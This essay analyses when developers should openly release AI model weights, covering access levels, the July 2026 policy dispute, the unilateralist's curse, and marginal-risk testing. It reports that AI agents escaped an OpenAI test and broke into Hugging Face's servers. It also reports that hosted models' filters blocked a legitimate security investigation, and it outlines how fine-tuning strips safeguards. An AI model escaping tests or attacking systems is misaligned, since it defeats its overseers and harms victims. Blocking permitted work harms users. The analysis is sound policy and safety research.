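# Deciding whether to openly release an AI model when others disagree

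## What an open release settles, and what people disagree about

An open-weight release publishes a trained AI model's parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba have released models this way. Anthropic keeps its parameters private and sells access to its models. OpenAI and Google mostly do the same, though both have published some models. The choice causes so much argument because nobody can take back a published model, so people who thought the release was a mistake have to live with it too.

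### From closed to open

A language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that does arithmetic with them. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. For a leading model, this costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Most of what that money buys ends up in the file. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's permission or servers.

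With hosted access, the model file stays on the developer's machines. A user types a request, or writes software that sends one, and gets an answer. The developer can log the request, refuse it, close the user's account or switch the model off for everyone.

There are several steps between a fully private model and a fully public one. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels of access, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a similar scale, slightly condensed here:

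| Access | What a user can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted, through an application | Use the developer's own product | Midjourney v7 |
| Hosted, through a programming interface (API) | Send requests from other software | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| Hosted, with fine-tuning | Also train the model further on chosen examples | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
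| Open-weight | Download the model, run it and change it | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 |
| Weights, training data and code | Also study how the developer made the model | BLOOM, whose licence restricts some uses |

Release becomes irreversible when a developer goes from offering fine-tuning on its own servers, which it can later withdraw, to posting the model file for download.

Most downloadable models are not fully open source, although people often call them that. Their developers usually publish neither the training data nor the training code, and some attach licence conditions. Those conditions are hard to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes.

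### What publication makes permanent

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. A few months later it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a model it could not withdraw in the same way. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare the two cases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and note that people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but a determined user will find a copy elsewhere. The developer can also post a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

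The developer also loses control of the safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and a person running the model privately can leave them out. Others come from training the model to refuse, and further training undoes that. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that this takes only a few dozen examples and a few minutes. Researchers have tried to build models that resist such retraining. As far as Casper and colleagues know, independent testers have confirmed resistance to at most several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, and even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data works better because it leaves no hidden knowledge to recover, but a filtered model can still use a textbook that someone gives it. Only one person needs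 to remove a model's safeguards and share the result, and thousands of models with their safeguards trained away are already in circulation.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues against restriction, and its best point is that hosted models share this weakness. Researchers removed the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, through the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to customers. So a rule that restricts only downloads leaves part of the problem in place. But a host that discovers the abuse can close the account or end the service, while someone who has published a model's weights has no comparable remedy.

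A developer probably won't discover misuse of a model it has released openly. A company that hosts a model can check who its customers are and look for patterns across their requests, but the developer can't do either once people run the model on their own machines. It can watch public sites for modified versions or guess from misuse of similar hosted models, but neither method reveals what a particular user is doing in private.

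### What openness offers

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) sort the benefits of open release into outside oversight, research, wider adoption and less concentrated power. Some of these researchers work for Z.ai, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, so they have a stake in the debate, but most of their list is not very controversial.

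Open release most clearly benefits research. Some work on how models function internally needs the weights, which an API does not provide. Outside scientists can also check a developer's claims without asking the developer. Other users care more about keeping data on their own machines, working with a poor internet connection, or adapting a model to a language that no large company considers worth supporting.

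Being able to run a model locally mattered a lot to Hugging Face in July 2026, after an autonomous AI system broke into its servers. Its engineers wanted to use AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 recorded events and work out what the intruder had done. They first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The engineers then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on their own machines, so the analysis sent no stolen credentials outside the company. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. According to a CNN report carried by KEYT, OpenAI later disclosed that the intruders were its own agents, which had escaped from a test. The agents escaped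 even though OpenAI had kept their weights private.

Permanence can also be a benefit, because users keep a downloaded model whatever happens to its developer, but they can lose access to a hosted one. In the summer of 2026, US export controls forced two of Anthropic's hosted models offline for nearly three weeks (Axios, *Anthropic's lonely island*).

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, considers preventing mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. This benefit is harder than the others to get from partial access. A developer can preserve much of the research value by giving vetted researchers deep access to a private model, but it still chooses who gets that access.

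### The dispute of July 2026

US officials had been considering measures against Chinese AI companies for some time. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had looked at putting several of them on a trade blacklist, which would have cut off US access without a licence. The idea revived after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost.

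On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Nvidia's copy from that day has 25 signatories. Google and OpenAI initially abstained but signed over the first weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported 235 signatories on 2 August, and Microsoft reported more than 270 on 3 August.

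On economics, the signatories argue that startups, universities and public bodies can build on an open model without training their own or paying top prices for every task, and that customers avoid depending on a single supplier. On security, they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models, that many outside reviewers find more flaws, and that relying on a few closed systems creates single points of failure. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers can't control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they don't think prohibition is the right response.

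Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company statement on 27 July that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and agreed that openness widens access, helps competition and gives customers more control. Amodei thought banning American businesses from using open models would do little for safety, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the people to worry about. Amodei asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against companies that train their models on rivals' outputs on an industrial scale, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The sharpest disagreement was over whether broad access favours defenders, since Amodei thought it at least as likely to favour attackers. Amodei's example was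 biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and treatments take years to reach everyone.

Both camps had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips, and cheap models that anyone can run increase demand for them, according to an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*. Microsoft and Google sell access to models through their services, and many of the letter's backers wanted to weaken Anthropic and OpenAI in the market, according to The Decoder. Anthropic sells closed models and was preparing to list on the stock market. Critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accused it of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei admitted that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but denied that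 this was ever the goal. The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's signing of the letter and, to a lesser degree, with Amodei's statement.

Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complained that self-interest on all sides had kept the debate shallow. That description seems fair. Self-interest is a reason to check each side's claims more carefully, but it doesn't show which are false.

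### Facts, values and authority

The two sides in July were disagreeing about at least three different things, and more evidence would help with them to very different degrees.

Some of the dispute is about facts, and the easiest fact to establish is what a given model can do. Two government bodies tested GLM-5.2's hacking ability in 2026, and their results came close to settling whether it was a serious hacking tool. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found it similar to Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released that February. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that it matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks and a slightly older model on long exercises, which put it some months behind the best closed models.

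Whether attackers or defenders gain more is also a question of fact, but a much harder one. Hugging Face's experience is evidence that defenders do. Saxe gives a reason to expect the reverse in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, arguing that attackers who used hosted models had to reveal their methods and targets to the host, that the risk of exposure deterred many of them, and that a capable open model removes that risk. Both effects are probably real, and nobody has measured which is larger. The answer may well differ by field, since a software company can sometimes issue a fix within days, but no one can vaccinate a population that fast. Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to decide such questions, but it can decide only part of them. Tests can show how much a model helps an attacker in a laboratory, but not how many attackers there will be or how quickly thousands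 of organisations will repair their systems. Much of that evidence arrives only after release, and in the case of a pandemic it would arrive only once the pandemic was under way.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had all the facts. Suppose, for illustration, that two people agree a release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to a disaster that kills a million people, and that it will certainly save two thousand lives through better medical software. On average, the release would lead to a thousand deaths and save two thousand lives, so a person who goes by averages would publish the model. A person who thinks some disasters are bad enough to deserve extra weight would withhold it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same point more cautiously, stating that even for models too weak to be dangerous, whether the benefits outweigh the added risk depends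 on the decision-makers' tolerance for risk.

A disagreement about values can easily look like one about evidence. The letter's signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants developers to test models before releasing them. Both positions appeal to evidence, but they differ on what to do while it is missing. That depends on whether a needless restriction or an irreversible release seems worse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an agenda for safety research, acknowledges that opening some models might enable acute misuse, and that keeping others closed might hold back science or concentrate a great deal of power.

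The remaining disagreement is about who may decide. Özcan and colleagues describe how, in mid-2025, Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's R1 scored higher on general benchmarks, and anyone could download it. General benchmarks don't measure knowledge of weapons, so this doesn't prove that R1 was equally dangerous. But no common standard applied to both companies, and each followed its own judgement. The signatories of the July letter would largely keep it that way. Amodei would make testing compulsory, and says this would work only if it were global and included the Chinese government. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) goes further and proposes that regulators, rather than developers, administer the levels of access.

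Evidence can do little to settle who should have the authority to decide on a release. Review boards' past records can show whether they tend to decide well, but not whether a company in Beijing owes people in Ohio or Nairobi a say, or whether the US government may speak for either. Mandatory testing raises the same question, because someone has to set the pass mark.

The US government's framework of August 2026 is voluntary and explicitly does not restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The same month, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, a successor to the model that Hugging Face had used. Vetted security partners examined it first, and Z.ai published the weights once it considered its safety evaluations complete, as Tse and colleagues describe. The weights were already public on Z.ai's judgement when Anthropic issued a report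 in late September arguing that the model posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it.

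## Recognising when one developer decides for everyone, and how much surer it should be

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, and could have done so even if every other AI company had objected. A group is in a unilateral situation when any one member can bring about an outcome for all of them, whatever the others think. Such groups tend to act too often, even when every member means well and judges carefully. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this tendency the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

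One of their examples is the rabbit in Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century many people there could have introduced wild rabbits, but almost nobody had. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, imported a dozen or two, reportedly expecting a few rabbits to do little harm. They multiplied and became a widely hated pest. Austin needn't have been unusually foolish, because with so many people able to release rabbits, only one had to misjudge the consequences.

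### Why the most favourable estimate wins

The argument rests on a small mathematical model. Suppose N actors can each carry out the same act, such as making a model with a certain capability available for download. They all want the world to be better off. The act has a true value V, positive if it does more good than harm and negative if it does more harm than good, but nobody knows V. Each actor's estimate equals V plus a random error. The errors are independent and equally likely to make an estimate too high or too low. An actor goes ahead if its own estimate is above zero.

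Now take an act that is in fact harmful, so V is negative. An actor wrongly goes ahead only if its error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero, which means larger than −V. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is smaller than x. One actor then holds back with probability F(−V). Because the errors are independent, all N hold back with probability F(−V) multiplied by itself N times, and the chance that at least one goes ahead is

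1 − F(−V)^N

F(−V) is normally less than one, so raising it to a higher power brings it closer to zero, and the chance that someone acts approaches one as N grows. The only exception is an act so bad that no possible error could make it look good.

If V is −1 and the errors follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve on which about two-thirds of errors are smaller than 1 in either direction, the harm is about the size of a typical error. F(1) is 0.84, so a single actor wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is about 50% with four actors, 58% with five and 82% with ten, even though each is no more reckless than the single actor.

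The problem is worst for moderately bad acts, where sensible people can disagree. If V is −2, at least one of ten actors goes ahead about 21% of the time, and if V is −3, about one time in 75. Good acts don't have a matching problem. If V is +1, five actors miss the opportunity only if all five are too pessimistic, which happens about one time in 10,000. So although each individual is as likely to overestimate an act's value as to underestimate it, the group's mistakes are almost always acting when it shouldn't.

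Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who gives an item the highest estimate wins it. The average estimate may be about right, but the highest is usually too high, so the winner tends to overpay. With standard normal errors, the highest of five estimates is too high by about 1.2 standard deviations on average, and the highest of ten by about 1.5. But a developer that publishes a harmful model harms everyone, whereas an auction winner who overpays loses only their own money.

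By the same arithmetic, the opposite bias arises when any one member of a group can block an act. If a release needed the consent of all ten reviewers, a good release would fail whenever the most pessimistic reviewer wrongly opposed it. The permanent members of the UN Security Council have this kind of power. Giving everyone a veto would therefore lead to too few releases instead of too many.

### How well the model fits AI developers

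To use any of this, a developer has to know how many others are in the same position. N is the number of developers that hold a model with comparable abilities, not the number of AI companies. Only Z.ai could publish GLM-5.2, but the public is affected by whether any model with such abilities can be downloaded, and any developer that holds one could release it. In CAISI's tests, Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6 was about as good at hacking as GLM-5.2, so at least two companies could have made that level of ability downloadable, and Z.ai did.

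It is easy to undercount the parties who could each release something on their own. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided to keep it secret. Counting only those governments would have missed the staff of The Progressive, an American magazine, who then pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed that secrecy kept nuclear policy in the hands of a small elite. Similarly, an employee or a thief with a copy of an AI model's weights can publish them, and any developer that reaches the same capability a few months later can release its own model.

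A developer that decides against a release can reconsider later, but a release can't be undone, so N should count decisions as well as deciders. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off an enormous explosion, and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out he reconsidered, fearing a German bomb, and confided in colleagues, which set the British bomb project in motion. He later concluded that the German threat had been smaller than it seemed. If a developer reviews a harmful release four times, with an independent error each time, it will go ahead with the same 50% probability as four developers who each decide once. One company's reviews would repeat many of the same errors, so the true probability would be lower, but it would still rise with each review.

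Separate companies' errors are also only partly independent. Developers read the same research and run many of the same tests, so they will often be wrong together, which weakens the curse. If half the variation in each developer's error comes from something they all share, the chance that at least one of ten developers releases a model with V at −1 is about 54% instead of 82%, roughly the same as with four or five fully independent developers. If all the errors were identical, ten developers would be no more likely to go wrong than one. But shared errors also make agreement less reassuring, since ten companies that rely on the same flawed test can all approve the same harmful model.

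The size of the errors matters as much as their independence. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, argues that estimates will be especially scattered when the worry is a small chance of an enormous disaster. There is little data on such events, so people depend on theoretical models, which give very different answers. The formula depends on how large V is compared with a typical error. Doubling the size of the errors raises the chance that at least one of five actors goes ahead with an act worth −1 from 58% to 84%. Estimates of how an AI model might contribute to a pandemic seem likely to be scattered in this way.

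Of the assumptions, a shared goal fits AI developers worst. They presumably want the world to be better off, but they also want customers, revenue and influence. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, separates errors caused by self-interest from the curse, which arises even among pure altruists. In practice the two add up. If each of five developers lets its commercial interest in openness raise its estimate by 0.5, the chance that someone publishes a model again worth −1 rises from 58% to 84%. A company that sells hosted access has the opposite incentive and may overestimate the harm. This makes it less likely to publish, but doesn't restrain the company with the highest estimate.

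Developers may also disagree about how much extra weight to give disasters, and then there is no single V for them to estimate. The company most in favour of release still decides for the rest, so release happens more often than most of them would like. But that company may not have made a mistake about the facts, and it may not see the others' refusals as evidence that it has.

A unilateral situation isn't always worth worrying about. Armstrong gives the example of a researcher whose software identifies a promising malaria drug and also flags possible side effects. The curse applies because many other researchers are screening molecules in competition, but the researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on, since many later stages of testing exist to find side effects. Similarly, most new businesses are probably worse ideas than their founders think, yet society benefits from letting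 founders try. Armstrong concludes that the curse matters most where no institution would catch the mistake, and gives future AI as a case that combines a new technology, weak regulation and a risk of extreme harm.

Open release is a good example of one developer deciding for everyone, at least for models with dangerous capabilities, because no one can withdraw a model once it is published. For a weak model this hardly matters, since the worst case is mild.

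None of this justifies applying the percentages above directly to Z.ai or Meta, but the general direction is more reliable. Adding another developer able to publish can't make publication less likely, whatever its motives and however much its errors overlap with the others', unless the existing developers become more cautious in response.

### How much surer a developer should be

Experienced bidders protect themselves from the winner's curse by bidding less than they think the item is worth. They ask what it would be worth if their estimate were the highest, since that is the only case where they have to pay. A developer deciding whether to release a model can reason the same way. The developer's choice changes little if someone else will publish a comparable model anyway, and it matters most if everyone else who could publish has declined. So the developer should estimate the value of release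 assuming that the others considered it and decided against it.

Bostrom and colleagues work out how much difference this makes in a simple case. Before anyone looks at the evidence, V follows a standard normal distribution, so it is as likely to be positive as negative. The errors in the actors' estimates also follow a standard normal distribution. The actors can't communicate, but they all act only if their own estimate exceeds the same threshold, T. The best T gives the group the highest expected value. If an actor's estimate is exactly this T and they learn that all the other estimates were lower, they should be indifferent between acting and not acting.

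The best threshold is zero for one actor. Bostrom and colleagues find that it rises to 0.54 for two actors and about 1 for four, and the same calculation gives about 1.5 for ten. In terms of confidence, an actor with an estimate of 0.54 who doesn't know anyone else's view should think the act is about 65% likely to be good.

| Actors able to act | Chance that an act with V = −1 happens if each follows its own estimate | Best threshold | Confidence needed, on one's own evidence alone | Chance that the same act happens if all use the threshold |
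|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0 | 50% | 16% |
| 2 | 29% | 0.54 | 65% | 12% |
| 4 | 50% | 1.0 | 76% | 9% |
| 10 | 82% | 1.5 | 86% | 6% |

If a developer acting alone would release a model when just over 50% sure that release is beneficial, it should want to be about 75% sure when three others could also release it. These thresholds assume that the good and bad outcomes are about equally large. If the worst outcomes are much larger than the best ones, even a lone developer needs to be more than 50% sure, and correcting for the unilateralist's curse raises the threshold further.

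The correction also prevents some good releases. If four actors are considering a modestly beneficial act, with V at 0.5, and each follows its own estimate, they miss the opportunity less than 1% of the time. If they all wait for an estimate of 1, they miss it 23% of the time. The higher threshold is still better on average, because the harm it prevents outweighs the benefits it loses, but people who rely on open models are right that caution has a downside.

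A developer rarely knows N exactly, but a rough estimate is enough because the threshold rises slowly once there are several actors. A developer that assumes four actors when there are ten will require 76% confidence instead of 86%, which is a smaller mistake than ignoring the other developers and requiring only 50%.

In the model, an actor should be more cautious when others are not. Suppose there are two actors and one makes no correction, so it will act on any estimate above zero. If it refuses, its estimate must have been negative, which is stronger evidence against acting than a refusal from a cautious actor. The other actor should therefore require an estimate of 0.84, instead of the 0.54 it would need if both were cautious.

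One careful actor can't protect the group. With four actors and V at −1, if one resolves never to act, the chance that someone acts falls only from 50% to 40%. This is a good reason to want a shared norm. Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity, under which well-meaning actors in a unilateral situation would act alone less readily, by enough to cancel the curse.

They doubt that people can carry out the full calculation, because humans are poor at this sort of reasoning and the value of a real act is seldom a single number. Both points apply to AI releases, but a developer can do a rough version without formulas. It can suppose that several competent companies with comparable models considered publishing and decided not to, write down their most likely reasons, and check whether its case for release still holds in light of them.

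The weight a refusal deserves depends on why the other company refused. Anthropic routinely keeps its models private, so its decision not to publish one is weak evidence that the model is dangerous. A refusal by a company that normally publishes its weights is much stronger evidence, because the company has given up something it usually wants. A company that is still training its model hasn't refused anything, so its silence isn't evidence. In the mathematical model, every silent actor has judged the act harmful. That isn't true of all real competitors, so a developer that counts every silent one as a refusal will be too cautious.

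### Why careful developers still make mistakes

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post that applies earlier work on juries, shows that the curse becomes much milder if well-meaning actors make this correction perfectly, but that even perfectly rational actors can still make mistakes at a surprisingly high rate if they can't talk to each other.

The post uses a simpler model. An act is either good or bad, with equal probability, and it happens if at least one actor chooses it. Each actor wants only the right outcome and receives one private signal, favourable or unfavourable, which is correct with some fixed probability, say 75%. The post proves that, with three or more actors, the obvious strategy of acting on a favourable signal and holding back on an unfavourable one is not an equilibrium. If everyone followed it, at least one actor could do better by changing strategy while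 the others kept to theirs.

An example with three actors shows why. Suppose the other two follow the obvious strategy and I receive a favourable signal. My choice matters only if neither of them acts, which would mean that both received unfavourable signals. All three signals are equally reliable, so mine cancels one of theirs and leaves one unfavourable signal. The chance that the act is good is then 25%, and I should hold back despite my own signal. With ten actors, the chance would be below 0.02%.

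But if everyone reasons like this, nobody acts, whatever their signal. I then can't infer anything about what the others saw from their inaction, so I should go back to trusting my own signal, which indicates that the act is probably good. Both "always act on a favourable signal" and "never act" are therefore self-defeating rules.

Actors can avoid this problem by acting on a favourable signal only some of the time. If actors with favourable signals often hold back, the others' inaction becomes weak evidence against acting, and at the right frequency it exactly offsets a single favourable signal. Each actor is then indifferent between acting and holding back, and none gains by changing strategy. With three actors whose signals are 75% accurate, each should act on a favourable signal about 70% of the time. With fifteen, this falls to about 15%. Companies wouldn't be expected to randomise their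 release decisions, so the practical implication is closer to that of the thresholds above. A favourable internal assessment should usually not be enough to justify release when many others could act on a favourable assessment of their own.

The result goes back to *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998), which studied juries that must be unanimous to convict. A single vote to acquit prevents conviction, just as a single release ends secrecy. A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent may reason that their vote matters only if every other juror wants to convict, and that the others would then probably have good reason to believe the defendant is guilty. If jurors think this way, a unanimity rule can produce many wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and a larger jury may even be more likely to convict an innocent person.

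In the release problem, if fifteen actors with 75% accurate signals all follow the obvious strategy, they carry out a bad act 99% of the time. The equilibrium strategy reduces this to 43%, but they then fail to carry out a good act 18% of the time. Averaged over good and bad acts, they are wrong in about 30% of cases. One actor deciding alone would be wrong in only 25%, so adding fourteen rational, altruistic people makes the decision slightly worse. If the same fifteen voted and followed the majority, they would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

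They do so badly because they have no way to combine what they know. Together they have plenty of information to get the answer right, but each sees only a fifteenth of it. An actor who sees that no one else has acted can't tell whether the other fourteen all received unfavourable signals or whether several received favourable ones and held back.

Adding more actors doesn't help. As their number grows without limit, the chance of carrying out a bad act settles at about 42%, and the chance of missing a good one at about 19%. More caution mostly trades one error for the other. If the actors want to be 70% sure before the act goes ahead, perhaps because it can't be undone, a very large group has about a 12% chance of carrying out a bad act but a 69% chance of missing a good one.

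These results depend on the signals being simple and equally strong. In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, an actor sometimes receives overwhelming evidence and can act on it with confidence, so careful actors do better as their numbers grow. When V is −1, the chance of wrongly acting falls from 16% with one actor to 6% with ten, as the table shows. When V is +1, the chance of wrongly holding back falls from 16% to about 3%. It is not obvious which model is closer to a real AI release. A developer can sometimes get very strong evidence about what its model can do, but evidence about how millions of strangers will use it is rarely that strong, so the more pessimistic model is hard to dismiss.

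Both models also assume that the actors can't talk to each other, which is a strange assumption to make about AI companies. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) responded to the jury result by adding communication between jurors and the possibility of a mistrial to the model. Under fairly general conditions, jurors could then vote according to their own evidence, and unanimity performed better than any other rule. This suggests that much of the damage comes from the lack of communication, and less of it from one actor's ability to decide alone. Developers that compare evidence before publishing could avoid many of the mistakes while keeping the same power to act unilaterally.

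### Whether people make the correction

Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, tested what people do when any one of them can decide for a group. They ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with another 847. Some experiments presented scenarios to professionals, including elected policymakers, doctors, judges, lawyers and AI researchers, while others had members of the public play games for money. Everyone who could force the outcome had the same goal but different information about whether forcing it would help.

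Lewis and colleagues found that people often force an outcome when their own information makes it look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. This naive behaviour produces the curse. But people also dislike being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which sometimes stops them from forcing one that looks good to them. The first tendency is usually stronger, so groups act too often. Fear of responsibility reduces this excess when only a few people have the power to act and they know that the stakes are high.

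The gap is easier to see in the fifth experiment, which Baldava's 2025 computer simulation *Unilateralist* reproduces. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group must open B if any member chooses it, and otherwise opens A. Each player privately receives a clue that points to one of the boxes, with a stated reliability between 51% and 100%. Before seeing the clue, players commit to how reliable it would have to be for them to choose B.

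In the simulation, the best threshold rises from about 75% for three players to 96% for forty. According to the rule Baldava fitted to the experimental data, real players barely adjusted for group size. With a one-cent prize, their average threshold was about 76% in groups of three and 77% in groups of forty. If forty people all used a threshold of 77%, they would open box B about nine times out of ten when the prize was in A. At the best threshold, they would make that mistake about one time in twenty.

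The players were about right in small groups, but probably not because they had thought through the problem, since they would then have become much more cautious in groups of forty. They responded instead to the size of the prize. When it rose from one cent to one dollar, the average threshold went up by about four percentage points, although the best strategy depends only on the probabilities. This made players in groups of three slightly too cautious and hardly helped those in groups of forty. It fits the fear of responsibility that Lewis and colleagues describe, which grows with the stakes but not with the number of other people who could also act.

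Some of this is encouraging for AI. Few companies can build a leading model, and their staff know the stakes are high, so they resemble the small groups in which the fear of responsibility did some good. But that fear may be weaker inside a company, where many people share a decision and nobody feels solely responsible. It may also be weaker for a developer that expects a rival to publish something similar within months. Unlike the participants in the experiments, an AI company might also gain from forcing an outcome that is bad for the group.

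There is some evidence that organisations can do better than the players in these games. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a 2003 study of federal auctions in which companies allowed for the winner's curse impressively well in their bids. It also cites a jury experiment from 2000 in which individuals responded to the strategic effects of a unanimity rule, although theory predicted the groups' verdicts less well. The post infers from this that many people, or at least some firms, make the correction by default. That seems plausible for auctions, since a firm that overpays finds out from its own accounts and can bid lower next time. A developer that publishes too readily gets much weaker feedback, because most of the harm would fall on other people, often with no clear link to its model. It may also publish many models without incident before the first of the rare disasters that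 matter most.

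## Measuring what the release would add

Before a developer can be 75% sure that a release is beneficial, it needs an estimate of the harm. Counting everything a bad actor could do with the model would overstate the harm, because much of that is already possible. A model that can explain how a disease spreads adds no risk if a textbook explains it just as well. Many assessments therefore estimate marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues set out this approach for open models in 2024, and Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes it as central to many analyses since.

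### Estimating marginal risk

The developer names a threat, works out how someone could already carry it out, lists the existing defences, and asks what releasing the model would change. In email fraud, for example, criminals already write convincing messages posing as a victim's bank, and many downloadable models write them well. Spam filters, payment checks and ordinary wariness stop most of these attempts. A new model that writes slightly better messages adds little, because writing quality isn't what limits fraudsters. If the model could also hold thousands of phone conversations at once in a cloned voice, it might add a lot more, since spam filters don't screen phone calls.

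A description of the threat should include the attacker. A model that is useless to a government weapons programme might still help a novice, and the reverse is also possible. Zhang finds that developers often leave their assumptions about the attacker unstated, and proposes that they specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they run any tests. Otherwise two companies can reach opposite conclusions about the same model because they assumed different attackers.

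The hardest part is usually deciding what counts as already available. Zhang notes that comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish. For example, CAISI compared the open-weight Kimi K3 with closed American models whose system-level safeguards had been switched off, to measure the most they could do. This is a sensible way to compare abilities, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. If the safeguards work well, attackers can use much less of a closed model's measured ability. Publishing an equally capable open model then adds a lot of risk, but it adds much less if attackers can easily get around the safeguards. The test scores would be the same in both cases, so an assessment also has to cover how well hosted models' safeguards withstand attack.

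### Testing without the safeguards

Developers of open models used to report mainly how often a model refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this measures the model as released, while a determined attacker will retrain it first. They therefore retrained gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI published it in August 2025, to find out how dangerous a hostile user could make it. They call this malicious fine-tuning, also known as worst-case fine-tuning.

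Refusals can hide what a model is able to do. One of their biology tests requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20%. The ordinary version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After retraining, it scored higher than the experts. A developer that had tested only the ordinary version would have wrongly concluded that the model was harmless on these questions.

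Removing refusals doesn't always matter this much. The original gpt-oss never refused any of OpenAI's hacking tests, so its ordinary scores already reflected most of what it could do.

### OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues imagined a strong attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They retrained one version of gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without damaging its general abilities. They then trained other versions to be as good as possible at biology or at hacking, using the same methods that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

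Wallace and colleagues compared the results with three leading open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. They didn't compare hacking ability with the other open models. For biology, they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, as a generous estimate of what an attacker could get from a hosted model by tricking it. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests.

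| Test | What it measures | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how that textbooks leave out | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Spotting errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon free response | Long answers on creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
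| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing errors in unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | Pathogens, virology and molecular biology | About equal | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access |
| Professional hacking puzzles | Breaking into deliberately flawed programs | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks | Carrying out an attack in several stages | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

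OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold for biology, which a model reaches when it meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available to the public but didn't significantly advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

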